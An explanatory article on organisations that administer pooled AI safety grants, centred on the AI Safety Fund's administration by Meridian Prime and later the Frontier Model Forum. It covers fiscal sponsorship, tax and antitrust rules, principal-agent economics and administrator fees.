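# Neutral intermediaries that administer jointly funded AI safety grants

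## What a grant intermediary is, and the fund that serves as the main case

A grant intermediary is an organisation that takes money from funders and passes it on to people who can do the work the funders want done. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, the funders include AI companies, foundations and a few wealthy individuals. The recipients work in university laboratories, non-profits and small firms. Two or more funders who agree to pay jointly for a set of grants form a coalition, and the money they hold together under one set of rules is a pooled fund. Someone has to keep that money, ask for proposals, choose among them and make sure the work gets done. The funders can do this themselves, but they often hire an outside organisation, called the fund's administrator.

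The AI Safety Fund (AISF) is a well-documented example. Four AI companies and four philanthropic funders announced it in October 2023 and chose the Meridian Institute to run it. Meridian is a US non-profit that had until then worked mostly on climate, food and public health.

### From a funder to a laboratory

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the four philanthropic funders. His family foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, gave $1,000,000 to Meridian Prime, an organisation in Dillon, Colorado, rather than directly to scientists. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a profile built from tax records, lists the grant's purpose as "Ai Safety Fund With the Frontier Model Forum". A label like that normally makes a gift restricted, meaning that the holder may not spend it on anything else. Meridian Prime's final tax return, republished on the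 site Siviq, shows about $11.1 million in net assets with donor restrictions at the end of September 2024 and only about $121,000 without.

Schmidt's $1 million went into a pool with the other funders' money, so nobody can trace which funder paid for which experiment.

In December 2024 Meridian Prime was inviting proposals from academic labs, non-profits, independent researchers and some for-profit firms. In a notice to its researchers, UC Santa Cruz (2024) named Meridian Prime as the funder, listed grants of $350,000 to $600,000, and mentioned no AI companies. To a grantee, the researcher or organisation that receives the money, the administrator appears to be the funder unless the grantee reads further.

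The grants go to research teams. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used AISF support to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, some with original micrographs and photographs, that measures how well an AI model can help someone whose virus experiment has gone wrong. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) described both projects and said the Nemesys material would be published only after a review of whether releasing it would be dangerous.

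### Who holds the money and who decides

People in this field use "administrator", "fiscal sponsor" and "regranting body" loosely, partly because one organisation can fill more than one of these roles. The roles are best distinguished by what the organisation holds and what it decides in each.

An administrator works for a coalition of funders. The funders decide what the pooled fund is for and how much goes into it, then delegate some or all of the remaining work, which can include holding the money, running calls for proposals, choosing grantees and managing the grants. Administrators therefore vary in how much power they have. Outside AI safety proper, ten American foundations share a pooled fund on AI and society that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, according to a listing on Granted AI, a grant-search site. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation is one of the ten and also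 one of the AISF's eight funders, so it has paid into two pools with different administrators.

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project with no charitable status of its own. The sponsor is legally responsible for the money but usually has little say in the work, which the project's own people direct. A 2025 grant from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety work, appears to follow this arrangement. The recipient was the Meaning Alignment Institute, but Longterm Wiki records The Hack Foundation as the "receiving charity".

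A donor who gives to a regranting body lets its staff, committee or chosen individuals decide who gets the money. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, opened a fund of this kind in 2026 with a seed grant of about $1 million. The launch post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, pitches it to donors of all sizes who want to back early-stage projects without putting in any of their own time.

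Meridian Prime filled all three roles at once. It administered the AISF for the coalition. Its business was fiscal sponsorship, and it was arguably the AISF's fiscal sponsor, because the fund seems never to have been a legal entity. Schmidt's foundation made its gift to Meridian Prime, which also issued its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents under its own name. On its final return, Meridian Prime reported the AISF as one of its own programmes, "a donor collaborative fund to further AI safety". To the extent that Meridian Prime and its advisers picked the grantees, it was also regranting the funders' money.

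### How the AI Safety Fund began

The companies behind the fund were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Earlier in 2023 the same four had founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, called it "a new industry body". "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The philanthropic funders were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt and Tallinn. Schmidt is listed under three names: Eric Schmidt in the fund's announcement, Schmidt Sciences on the FMF's later pages, and the family foundation in the list of donors.

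All eight were named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, which gave a total of more than $10 million but no breakdown. By late 2025 the FMF was calling it a $12 million initiative. Besides Schmidt's $1 million, only one other contribution has been found. OpenAI's non-profit gave $1 million in 2024, its largest single grant that year, according to AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, a short summary of a news report. Impala, a database of non-profits, also lists OpenAI Inc among Meridian Prime's funders. Most of the money has not been publicly attributed to particular funders.

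The fund's stated purpose was to support independent researchers around the world, in universities, research institutes and startups. Above all, the funders wanted new ways to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and new techniques for red teaming, which the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) defined as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The FMF's later notice, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, restricted funding to projects that studied deployed versions of state-of-the-art general-purpose models. The fund has since made two rounds of grants, totaling a little over $9 million.

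There was also a political reason for the fund. Earlier in 2023 the FMF's members had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities in the companies' systems. In the announcement of the fund, the FMF called the AISF an important part of keeping that pledge. The companies' money was therefore partly philanthropy and partly a way to keep a public promise. That promise would be worth much less if the outsiders looking for faults answered to the companies, so the companies had their own reason to care who ran the fund.

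### Meridian and its affiliates

The Meridian Institute opened in 1997. In its closure notice, Meridian Institute (2025) called itself a "nonprofit consultancy" and listed climate, food systems, disaster risk, resilience and public health among its subjects. It brought together people who disagreed and helped them work out a plan. Todd Barker, its chief executive, started out as a mediator, facilitator and strategist on the cleanup of the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant. The Gund Institute for Environment's *Todd Barker*, a university profile, describes Meridian as a "trusted third party" in controversial disputes. Kindora's *Meridian Institute* reports revenue of $38.1 million for tax year 2023 and lists 56 foundation funders.

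The coalition got an organisation with long experience of handling money and meetings for parties who did not fully trust one another, though that experience did not make it an expert on AI.

Documents about the AISF give different names for its administrator. In October 2023 the FMF said the Meridian Institute would administer the fund, but Meridian named Meridian Prime in its launch notice, which Granted AI reposted. The following April, the FMF used both names on a single page. The two were separate legal entities. Barker ran both, as well as a third affiliate, the Meridian Implementation Fund. Cause IQ's *Meridian Implementation Fund* lists that affiliate as a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that may lobby freely. Meridian Prime was a 501(c)(3), the usual form of US charity, which can receive tax-deductible gifts.

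Meridian Prime, the AISF's legal home, dated only from 2022 and had no employees. In its first years it filed the postcard return that the US tax authority reserves for very small organisations, and it reported no contributions for the year to September 2023. In the next twelve months, the fund's first year, Meridian Prime took in about $12.9 million, though not all of it was for the AISF. It evidently had little money or activity before the AISF arrived. The Institute's staff presumably did the work. The two bodies also had the same board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, so trouble at the Institute was likely to affect the fund.

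Meridian ran out of money and closed in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum then took over the AI Safety Fund and has since "managed the fund directly," according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

The FMF is also a non-profit, but it is a 501(c)(6), the tax category for business leagues and trade associations, though it says it does no lobbying. Member firms fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to its *Our mission* page. Amazon and Meta have joined since the founding, bringing the membership to six. In its first year, to June 2024, the FMF received $2,000,000 in membership dues and about $1,100 from all other sources, according to its return on Siviq. It paid out no grants that year. Meridian held all of the AISF's money at that time.

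### Two meanings of "neutral"

The FMF's April 2024 notice called Meridian Prime the fund's "independent administrator". Independence of this kind means that the funders don't control the administrator, but people usually also want a neutral party to have no stake in what the research finds.

An intermediary can be independent of its funders and still have a stake in what the research finds, and the reverse is also possible. A charity that campaigns for a ban on advanced AI might take no orders from any company, yet be pleased by a study showing that a chatbot can help a terrorist and a little disappointed by one showing that it can't. A payments firm with no opinion about AI would have no such stake, but it would send the money wherever the funders told it to. A fund like the AISF should have neither problem, because its grantees test products that some of its funders sell, and a bad result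 is bad news for the company that made the model.

Meridian seems to have had little stake in what the research found. It did not sell AI models or advocate for positions on them. Like any consultancy, it had an interest in keeping its clients happy. That interest matters, but it is weaker than wanting a particular scientific result.

Control is easier to check, because American non-profits must answer questions about it on their tax returns. Meridian Prime reported that it had no members or stockholders, that no one outside its board could appoint a director, and that its decisions needed no one else's approval. Its board of eight included Christie Todd Whitman, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The FMF reported that each voting member appoints one director. The number of directors listed as "independent" on the return doesn't show who controls the board, because the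 tax authority's test is roughly whether directors draw pay from the organisation or do business with it, regardless of who appointed them. Meridian Prime counted all eight of its directors as independent, and the FMF counted four of its five, although its directors that year included people from the companies.

The eight funders had no formal control over Meridian Prime, but they still had ties to it. In its launch notice, Meridian called the FMF a partner and promised to draw on the expertise of the FMF's member companies. The FMF announced an advisory committee for the fund that was to include experts from AI companies, independent experts, and people with grantmaking experience. A company with no vote on the administrator's board could therefore still have an employee present for discussions of the proposals.

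The FMF is not a neutral administrator in either sense. Its members appoint its board, finance it, and make the models that the grantees test. That does not show it will run the fund badly, since it knows far more about frontier AI than Meridian did and a fund can be useful without being neutral. But the change of administrator also shifted power among the funders. According to the FMF's 2025 annual report, the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt and Tallinn have no directors on the board that now oversees the fund's manager, while Amazon and Meta, which are not among the eight funders, have one each.

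## Why coalitions hire an outside administrator

The AI Safety Fund's backers hired Meridian to administer it, although they could have used an organisation of their own. The Frontier Model Forum already existed in October 2023, and it runs the fund today. Its announcement mentioned Meridian's appointment in one sentence and gave no reason for it, so the reasons have to be inferred from the fund's circumstances and from what other grantmakers and economists have written about similar arrangements.

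### Fewer agreements

If N funders jointly pay for M grants and each funder signs with every grantee, they need N × M agreements. If they use an administrator, each funder and each grantee signs once with the administrator, for a total of N + M. The AISF had 8 funders and has made 23 grants, which would require 184 agreements under direct funding and 31 with an administrator. A 24th grant would add eight agreements under direct funding and one with an administrator.

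The overhead of making grants directly would be out of proportion to the sums involved. A little over $9 million spread across 184 agreements comes to about $50,000 each, and every agreement would need its own legal work, checks and reports. EA Funds makes a similar argument to its donors, saying that someone who gives alone pays close to the full overhead on each grant, while a fund can reuse the same administrative processes.

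But no sensible coalition would sign 184 agreements. The eight funders could have divided the list, paid for about three grants each and signed only 23 agreements. Or one funder could have collected money from the other seven and made all the grants, which takes 7 + 23 = 30 agreements, one fewer than with Meridian. Reducing the number of agreements is therefore a reason to use a single hub, but not a reason to choose an outsider for the role.

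If the funders divided the list, each research team would depend on a single funder, possibly the company whose model it was testing. Choosing a lead funder would require one of them to take on that role.

### Rivals and competition law

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sell competing products. If Google had managed the pooled money, OpenAI would have been paying a competitor to commission tests of OpenAI's models. One of the philanthropic funders could have led instead, but it would have done the work and taken the blame for the other seven funders. With an outside administrator, no funder has to lead, and the rivals can agree once on the fund's purpose instead of bargaining over each of its 23 grants.

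The companies also have a legal reason to keep such conversations short. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts agreements between competitors. Rivals planning safety research together could end up describing unreleased products or agreeing not to pursue some line of development, and a regulator might object to either.

Joint research is not in itself illegal. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) recommended that AI developers pool resources on safety problems where antitrust law allowed it. Federal guidelines from 2000 gave American companies a written test. They presumed a joint research venture lawful if at least three independent efforts outside it had the means and the incentive to do closely similar work, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the think tank ITIF. That test gets harder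 to pass as more of the leading developers join a venture. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into possible replacements in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The guidelines were therefore in effect when the AISF's founding companies set up the fund, but no longer in effect when the FMF took it over.

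Worry about antitrust law seems to affect what AI companies do. A March 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that AI developers fear that cooperating with competitors will bring scrutiny from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a joint safety evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025, which covered only models already on the market, and quotes Anthropic asking for more clarity about what the law allows. Just Security cites the same fear to explain why US companies have failed to work together against foreign developers who copy their models.

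An administrator helps somewhat, because the companies no longer need to trade views on individual proposals. But it does not make coordination lawful, and a shared agent can make collusion easier. Bernheim and Whinston (1985), in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, modelled firms that independently choose agents to handle their marketing, and found an equilibrium in which every firm charges the cartel price. The danger is smaller for a grant fund because it sets no prices, but an administrator that hears every company's plans could pass them to the others.

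Competition law was probably a minor reason, at most, for the AISF to use an outside administrator. The companies were already meeting in the FMF, and the subject doesn't appear in the fund's announcements. However, the fund paid only for research on deployed models. Whatever the motive, this rule would have kept the companies' unreleased products out of the discussion.

### Staff, speed and a legal home

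The four companies announced the FMF's first executive director, Chris Meserole, on the same day as the AISF. An organisation that had only just found its director was not ready to run a $10 million grant programme. The companies knew the models well, but they still needed somebody to write the calls for proposals, check applicants, sign contracts and follow up on reports.

Besides handling paperwork, a specialist grantmaker can, according to EA Funds, find small projects that have no publicity, compare new applications with many earlier ones, and warn grantees about common problems. This takes a lot of work relative to the money involved. EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which the new Transformative AI Fund replaces, has made more than 820 grants since 2017 with just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. EA Funds was asking for donations when it described these benefits,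 and it acknowledges that some well-connected donors may find better projects themselves.

Most of these advantages come from experience in the fund's field. Meridian could handle the operations, but it was new to AI and had to rely on the fund's advisory committee for much of its judgement.

Using an existing charity also saves time. A new one has to incorporate, recruit a board and apply for tax-exempt status, while Meridian Prime already had a board and a bank account on the day of the announcement. Delays can stop projects from happening, because applicants who can't get money in time may take a safer option, such as a PhD place, as EA Funds notes.

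Meridian announced the first round of grants in April 2024, about six months after the launch. That is respectable for a new fund, but it does not prove that an outside administrator was necessary. Meridian saved time partly by skipping an open competition. The first grants went to "solicited grantees", researchers whom Meridian had approached, and the Frontier Model Forum promised open calls for later rounds.

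The drawback of a borrowed legal home is that the fund depends on the host's survival.

### Credibility

When a company pays for a test of its own model and picks the tester, readers have good reason to wonder whether it passed over stricter ones. Even if every researcher is honest, the company can bias the body of research by repeatedly hiring teams that tend to write lenient reports. It can't do this if an outside administrator chooses the teams.

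The FMF clearly cared about independence. Its April 2024 notice described the administrator, the researchers and the evaluations they would produce as "independent". The companies' White House pledge also depended on that independence.

The strongest argument for hiring an outside administrator is independence. A coalition can't make itself an independent party, even if it has a year to hire staff and found a charity.

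Choosing grantees is only one of the decisions that shape research. The funders had set the subject before Meridian received any proposals, so a study of whether a company's unreleased model was safe enough to release would have been ineligible, however independent the administrator was. Although outsiders in 2024 could find out who sat on Meridian Prime's board, they had little means of checking how it had made its choices, and they could not see who else had been considered because Meridian had invited the first grantees.

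### What the funders give up

An administrator's fee comes out of money that could have paid for research. For a fund as small as the AISF, an administrator may still cost less than permanent staff, so the fee is probably not the main objection to hiring one.

A more serious problem is the administrator's distance from the technical work. AI models improve so fast that a hard test can become easy before its results are published. Many of the people who know which tests will soon be useless are employed by the AI companies, and a neutral administrator has to limit their influence. Relying on them more will probably improve its grants, but it also weakens its independence. The AISF's mixed advisory committee was a compromise between expertise and independence.

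Administrators also have their own aims. An administrator that wants the next contract has a reason to avoid grants that might embarrass a client. It may also prefer large grants to established institutions, because a $25,000 grant can take nearly as much paperwork as a $500,000 one. EA Funds says that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs, and that many institutional funders don't make grants that small. The funders would have trouble noticing either habit, because they see a list of winners but not the proposals that the administrator dropped.

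### Several principals, one agent

Hiring an administrator creates what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which a principal can't observe everything its agent does and tries to set the agent's pay so that the agent does what the principal wants. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyzes what happens when several principals share one agent, and distinguishes two cases. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already holds the decision and several parties try to influence it, as when different levels of government tax the same firm. In delegated common agency, the parties choose to hand the decision to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they share a sales broker and as a coalition does when it hires an administrator.

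In the model, each principal independently announces what it will pay for each possible outcome. The agent adds up the offers and picks an action. The principals then see the outcome but not the action, and pay what they announced.

Write q for the funders' combined benefit from an outcome and y for their total payment. Funders who cooperated fully would steer the agent towards whatever gives the highest expected value of q − y. When N funders act separately, they end up with an action and a payment that maximise the expected value of

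q/N + ((N − 1)/N) × y₀ − y

where y₀ is the total payment that the funders offer in equilibrium. Each funder in effect counts one Nth of the combined benefit, takes the other funders' offers as given, and bears the whole cost of anything extra.

When each funder decides separately, the result is free-riding. In an invented example, careful checking of the grantees' work would be worth $10,000 to each of eight funders, and the administrator would need another $30,000 to do it. The funders should pay for it together, because their combined benefit would be $80,000. But a funder acting alone would have to pay $30,000 for a $10,000 benefit, so it declines. Bernheim and Whinston prove that this free-riding leads to too little effort when the agent (here, the administrator) dislikes risk and getting more effort requires tying its pay more strongly to results.

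In the model's equilibrium, funders who want different things adjust their offers to the administrator until only the sum of their benefits matters. They get the resulting action at the lowest total cost. If their interests cancel exactly, so that one funder's gain is always another's loss, the administrator collects a flat payment and chooses the action it prefers.

In the AI Safety Fund (AISF), the funders' preferences could offset one another. Each company would presumably prefer a harsh test of a rival's model to one of its own, and the philanthropic funders have no model to protect. To the extent that these preferences offset one another, the administrator's own preferences decide the outcome. A mixed coalition may therefore leave its administrator freer than a single funder would, and whether that is good depends on the administrator's judgement.

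The model also allows almost any division of the gains, as long as no funder does worse than it would without the agent. A funder that supplies half the money therefore can't count on getting half of what it wants.

Bernheim and Whinston show that principals acting separately can get the same result as if they had cooperated when the agent already prefers what they jointly want, has no preference among the actions open to it, or does not mind risk. An administrator with no stake in what the research finds comes fairly close to having no preference about which good proposal wins. But it still has a preference about how hard to work, so the free-riding problem remains for effort.

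A coalition can also avoid the problem by deciding together. Bernheim and Whinston treat principals who act collectively, such as the shareholders of a public company, as a single principal, even if they disagree among themselves. A pooled fund with one set of rules formally makes its funders a single principal too, but a funder may still call the administrator privately, hint at future business, or have an employee on the advisory committee. Each of these is a small separate offer to the common agent.

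The paper considers a solution in which the principals pay an intermediary, and only the intermediary deals with the agent, here the researcher. This achieves the best result the principals could have reached by cooperating, provided that the intermediary is indifferent to risk and the principals cannot deal with the agent directly. Meridian Prime had about $121,000 in unrestricted assets, too little to take on the risk of how experiments turned out. An AI company can usually deal with a safety researcher directly, by offering a job, a contract or early access to a model, whoever administers the grant.

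All this shows the direction of the pressures more clearly than their size. Funders of research seldom pay administrators by results, and it is hard to see how they could, since nobody can say in advance what a safety evaluation should find.

### Coalitions that kept the decisions

Some funders have managed without an outside administrator. OpenAI and Anthropic needed none for their joint evaluation, which involved two companies and no grantees. EA Funds is a regranting body whose own staff make the grants, so its donors don't have to agree on anything beyond giving it the money. The new fund has a full-time head and was recruiting an officer who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. The AISF also stopped using an outside administrator in 2025, when the FMF took it in-house.

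AI Forge, a US government programme, falls in between. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, and the National Science Foundation developed it to fund university research on AI interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA's June 2026 announcement, *AI Forge*, said that a non-profit would administer the programme's forum of universities, companies and government bodies, but did not name one. The administrator appears to be Riverside Research, a defence research non-profit. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, says on its page *About AI Forge* that Riverside Research posts the calls, forwards submissions, tells applicants the results and negotiates subcontracts with the winners.

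A Governing Council, not Riverside Research, decides which teams may present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", picks the final teams, and later watches them demonstrate their results. AI Forge is thus a new example of a coalition that hires an outsider to handle the process, but a poor example of neutral administration as the AISF advertised it.

Speed seems to have been a large part of the appeal of an outside administrator. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, described projects of up to a year at $750,000 to $3 million or more each, though the first round capped them at $1.5 million including overhead. It asked whether each university had ever signed a government-related subcontract within 30 days of selection and, if not, what had caused the delay. Delays matter for one-year projects because six months of legal review would take half as long as the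 research itself.

Credibility matters less here than it did for the AISF, because the thirteen government sponsors that GovSignals lists don't sell AI models and want to know whether the models will work for them. Still, eight frontier AI companies took part in the workshop that defined the research challenges, and DARPA told universities that it might show their submissions to advisers from such companies. This keeps people with technical knowledge close to the decisions, and DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. But a university with a research idea that could reflect badly on one of those companies might hesitate to submit it.

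It is too early to judge the results because in August 2026 the programme had 129 participating institutions but no active projects. A later page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, describes a second cycle of challenges and adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which includes checking scientific work by AI systems that exceed human expertise.

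## How the money is held, passed on and charged for

When Eric Schmidt's family foundation paid $1 million to Meridian Prime for the AI Safety Fund, the money became Meridian Prime's property. The charity owns what funders give it, but tax law, accounting rules and private agreements limit what it may do with the money.

### Inside the sponsor or outside it

American tax law does not define fiscal sponsorship, according to UT Law CLE, which runs University of Texas courses for practising lawyers. Lawyers classify the arrangements by letter, following a 1993 book by the lawyer Gregory Colvin. The two most common are Model A and Model C, according to Northeastern Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025).

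In Model A, the project is part of the sponsor. According to Adler & Colvin's *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship*, the project's founders become the sponsor's employees or volunteers, and the sponsor has complete authority over the work and the spending. The founders may have a contractual right to leave and take the project with them, including its debts. Until they leave, they should raise money and direct the work only as the sponsor's agents, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Donor Intent*.

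In Model C, the project is a separate body. The sponsor approves it in advance, collects donations for its work, pays them out to it as grants and requires reports on the spending. The project hires its own staff, signs its own contracts and buys its own insurance, so the sponsor has less control but also fewer liabilities, according to The NewsLink Group (2026). *The Models*, a summary of the different forms, explains that under both models donations are the sponsor's own assets when they arrive.

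If a three-person team wants to test AI models for dangerous skills, a sponsor under Model A employs the team and signs the contract for its computing. Under Model C, the team needs its own company or association and has to cover any overspending on computing itself.

The AISF looked most like Model A. Meridian Prime listed it among its own programmes, and the fund seems to have had no separate body of its own. The laboratories the fund paid were ordinary grantees, not Meridian projects.

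### The last word on spending

The central rule is that the sponsor must keep discretion and control over the money. *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), sets out one version of this rule. It allows a charity to give money to organisations that are not charities without endangering its own tax exemption, as long as it keeps control and discretion over how the money is used. The charity in the ruling paid only for specific projects that served its own purposes, and it kept records of the spending. The ruling matters for a fund like the AISF, which accepted proposals from some for-profit firms.

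A similar test determines whether a donor can deduct a gift from taxable income. The charity must have full control of the money and discretion over its use, according to a revenue ruling that Tax Notes reproduces.

The sponsor may accept money for a stated purpose, but it must remain free to spend that money itself or give it to a group other than the one that raised it, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Fiscal Sponsorship*. UT Law CLE's *Working Through Intermediaries* summarizes the IRS's position as treating a gift from A to B earmarked for C as a gift from A to C. If Google had given Meridian Prime $500,000 on condition that it went to one named laboratory, then for tax purposes Google would probably have made a grant to that laboratory, with Meridian Prime only passing the money on. A funder can also exert too much control while the project is running.

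Sponsors that ignore the rule can lose their tax exemption. In 2015, the IRS revoked the exemption of a charity that had paid for a network of schools abroad without adequate records or control (*Determination Letter 201511033*). It did so mainly because too much of the charity's activity served private or other non-exempt interests. As a fallback, the IRS found that the charity had been a mere conduit, so its donors could not deduct their gifts.

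This rule helps a neutral administrator refuse a funder that tries to choose a grantee. The administrator can reply that obeying would put its exemption at risk, which is easier than arguing about scientific integrity. But the rule only requires that the administrator be able to refuse. An administrator that considers every suggestion from its funders, records its own decision and always agrees would probably comply. The rule also protects charitable purposes rather than independent research, so a safety study that flatters its funders can still be charitable.

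### Restricted money

The donor's terms set the restriction, which can be as broad as AI safety research or as narrow as the AISF. The donor can safely name the purpose, but naming the final recipient risks turning the sponsor into a conduit.

Restricted money can sit in the same bank account as other money, but it is recorded separately in the books as net assets with donor restrictions. At Meridian Prime, it made up about 99% of net assets in September 2024.

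The label on a gift may not show all of its terms. Cause IQ lists a second $1 million grant to Meridian Prime, from the charity Founders Pledge, for "General Support", which a recipient can normally spend on anything within its mission. Jaan Tallinn has made other gifts through Founders Pledge, so this may have been his contribution to the AISF. If it was, either a private agreement restricted the money or Meridian Prime could legally have spent it on something else.

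### Foundation money in a trade association

The AISF's funders include private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. Among them are the Packard and McGovern foundations and Schmidt's family foundation. A private foundation owes tax on a grant to an organisation unless the recipient is a public charity or one of a few similar bodies, or the foundation exercises "expenditure responsibility", as the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out. Meridian Prime reported that it was a publicly supported charity, so the foundations could pay it without this procedure. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), so they would have to follow the procedure to avoid the tax on a grant to it.

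Expenditure responsibility has several steps:

1. The foundation looks into the recipient's history, managers and practices before it pays.
2. An officer of the recipient signs a commitment to repay any money not used for the grant's purpose, report every year, keep its books open to the foundation and not spend the grant on lobbying or elections.
3. The foundation collects the reports.
4. The foundation reports the grant to the IRS on its own annual return, including any misuse that it knows of.

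The IRS enforces the paperwork strictly. When one foundation left a grant off its return and added it in an amended return after the deadline, the IRS held that the foundation had failed the test and that the grant was taxable.

A recipient that is not a 501(c)(3) charity must also keep the grant in a separate fund dedicated to charitable purposes until all the money is spent, under the IRS's *Expenditures for noncharitable purposes* (2012). These rules do not bar a foundation from paying the FMF. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Can a Private Foundation Make Grants to Organizations Other Than Public Charities?*, calls the process "somewhat cumbersome" but says many foundations use it regularly.

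So Packard or McGovern could give new money to the AISF today, but with more paperwork than in 2023. The companies in the coalition don't face these rules, because they are not private foundations.

The foundations had given their existing money to Meridian Prime, which transferred it to the FMF when Meridian Prime closed. Expenditure responsibility binds private foundations, so it would not normally apply to a transfer by a public charity. The 1968 ruling is more relevant, since Meridian Prime was giving charitable money to a trade association and needed some assurance about how the association would use it. Because Meridian Prime was closing, it could not rely on later progress reports for that assurance. The obvious solution is a contract that binds the FMF to the money's original purpose, but neither organisation appears to have published one.

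The FMF's accounts suggest that it holds the AISF money separately. Meridian Prime sent it $7 million on June 11, 2025, in the financial year that ended that month, yet the FMF's annual report gives its operating revenue for that year as $3,000,000. The FMF evidently left the AISF money out of that figure, though it could have done so without keeping the money in a separate fund.

### The sponsors that AI safety groups use

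Research groups need fiscal sponsors too. Sponsors in AI safety include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the special projects programme of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and Ashgro. Some groups use general sponsors such as Players Philanthropy Fund in Maryland and The Hack Foundation, which received Tallinn's grant for the Meaning Alignment Institute.

Public records show money moving through these organisations but often don't make clear whose work it pays for. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave $741,500 to Sangro Inc, which trades as Ashgro, and $804,000 to Players Philanthropy Fund, according to Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc*. The stated purpose of both grants was "fund charitable activities", which could describe almost anything a charity does. A funder's tax return on Siviq gives more detail, listing $219,000 to Rethink Priorities for research on good practice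 in AI governance in Europe, and a grant to Players Philanthropy Fund with nearly the same description. One project may have changed sponsors between payments, or two groups may have been working together.

The records are also a poor guide to which sponsors are taking new projects in late 2026. BERI filed a return for the 2024 financial year. Its assets grew more slowly that year, or shrank faster, than those of about 98% of similar non-profits, according to Siviq's ranking. Ashgro and Players received large grants in 2025. A group choosing a sponsor now would have to ask each candidate whether it still takes new projects, since other sponsors have closed with their clients' money in their accounts.

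### Paying late, and paying directly

A coalition of funders can operate without a charity as its intermediary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) fills that role in the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic, which also support the AISF. Applicants use a government portal and winners sign a funding agreement, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

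Each funder of the Alignment Project may score the proposals by its own criteria, and not all the contributions are cash. Amazon Web Services provides computing, and private investors may put venture capital into commercial projects. Such different contributions must be hard to hold in one account under one set of rules. For the same reason, the project gives its funders more say over individual proposals than a strict pooled fund would.

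The project normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers submit reports on their milestones. A team with a £600,000 grant over twelve months would spend about £50,000 before its first payment arrived. A university can cover that easily, but a new non-profit may not be able to. The guidance allows payment in advance in exceptional cases. Payment in arrears protects the funders if a project stops early. It also leaves more unspent money with whoever holds the fund, so grantees have more to lose if the holder fails.

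OpenAI's non-profit has given money both through a pool and directly. Its *Form 990*, the tax return for 2024, lists $1 million given to Meridian Prime for the AISF and 14 "Superalignment" research grants, mostly to universities, totaling about $4.9 million. That year, the non-profit gave almost five times as much directly to researchers under its own name as it put into the neutral pool.

### What an administrator costs

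Sponsors and administrators usually take a fee from the money they handle. US law sets no standard rate, though the IRS can tax a private foundation that pays unreasonable administrative expenses. Neither Meridian nor the FMF appears to have published what it charged the AISF, so the example below uses an invented rate of 8% on a fund of $12 million.

If the administrator charges when the money arrives, it takes 8% of $12 million, or $960,000, and leaves $11.04 million for grants. That fee would pay for a little more than two average AISF grants. If the administrator instead adds 8% to each grant as it goes out, the fund can grant about $11.11 million ($12 million ÷ 1.08), and the fee is about $889,000.

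The difference of roughly $71,000 is small, but it would grow if the administrator closed early. Suppose the administrator charged the full $960,000 at the start, then transferred the remaining $7.5 million to a successor that also charged 8% upfront. The successor's fee would add $600,000, bringing the total to $1.56 million, or 13% of the fund. If fees were instead charged as each grant was paid out, the fund would pay only one fee per grant. A coalition concerned that its administrator might close early should therefore choose this arrangement.

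Interest can cover part of the cost. Meridian Prime earned $238,234 on its money in the year to September 2024, about a quarter of the hypothetical $960,000 fee. The agreement between the fund and the administrator determines who keeps that income, and it is worth specifying this in the contract when a pool will be held for two years.

A percentage fee strengthens an administrator's preference for large grants. At 8%, the administrator earns $40,000 on a $500,000 grant and $2,000 on a $25,000 one. Charging for actual costs avoids this, but gives the administrator little reason to keep them down.

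The FMF could run the AISF without charging a fee by paying the staff out of its member companies' dues. That would leave more money for research but make the fund more dependent on those companies.

### The AI Safety Fund's accounts

The AISF has published no accounts of its own. The best substitute is Meridian Prime's tax data on Siviq, which covers all the money Meridian Prime handled. Some of that money probably had nothing to do with AI, since Impala lists the Rockefeller Foundation and the New Tamarind Foundation among Meridian Prime's funders.

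| Period | Entry | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2024 | Gifts and grants received | $12,862,406 |
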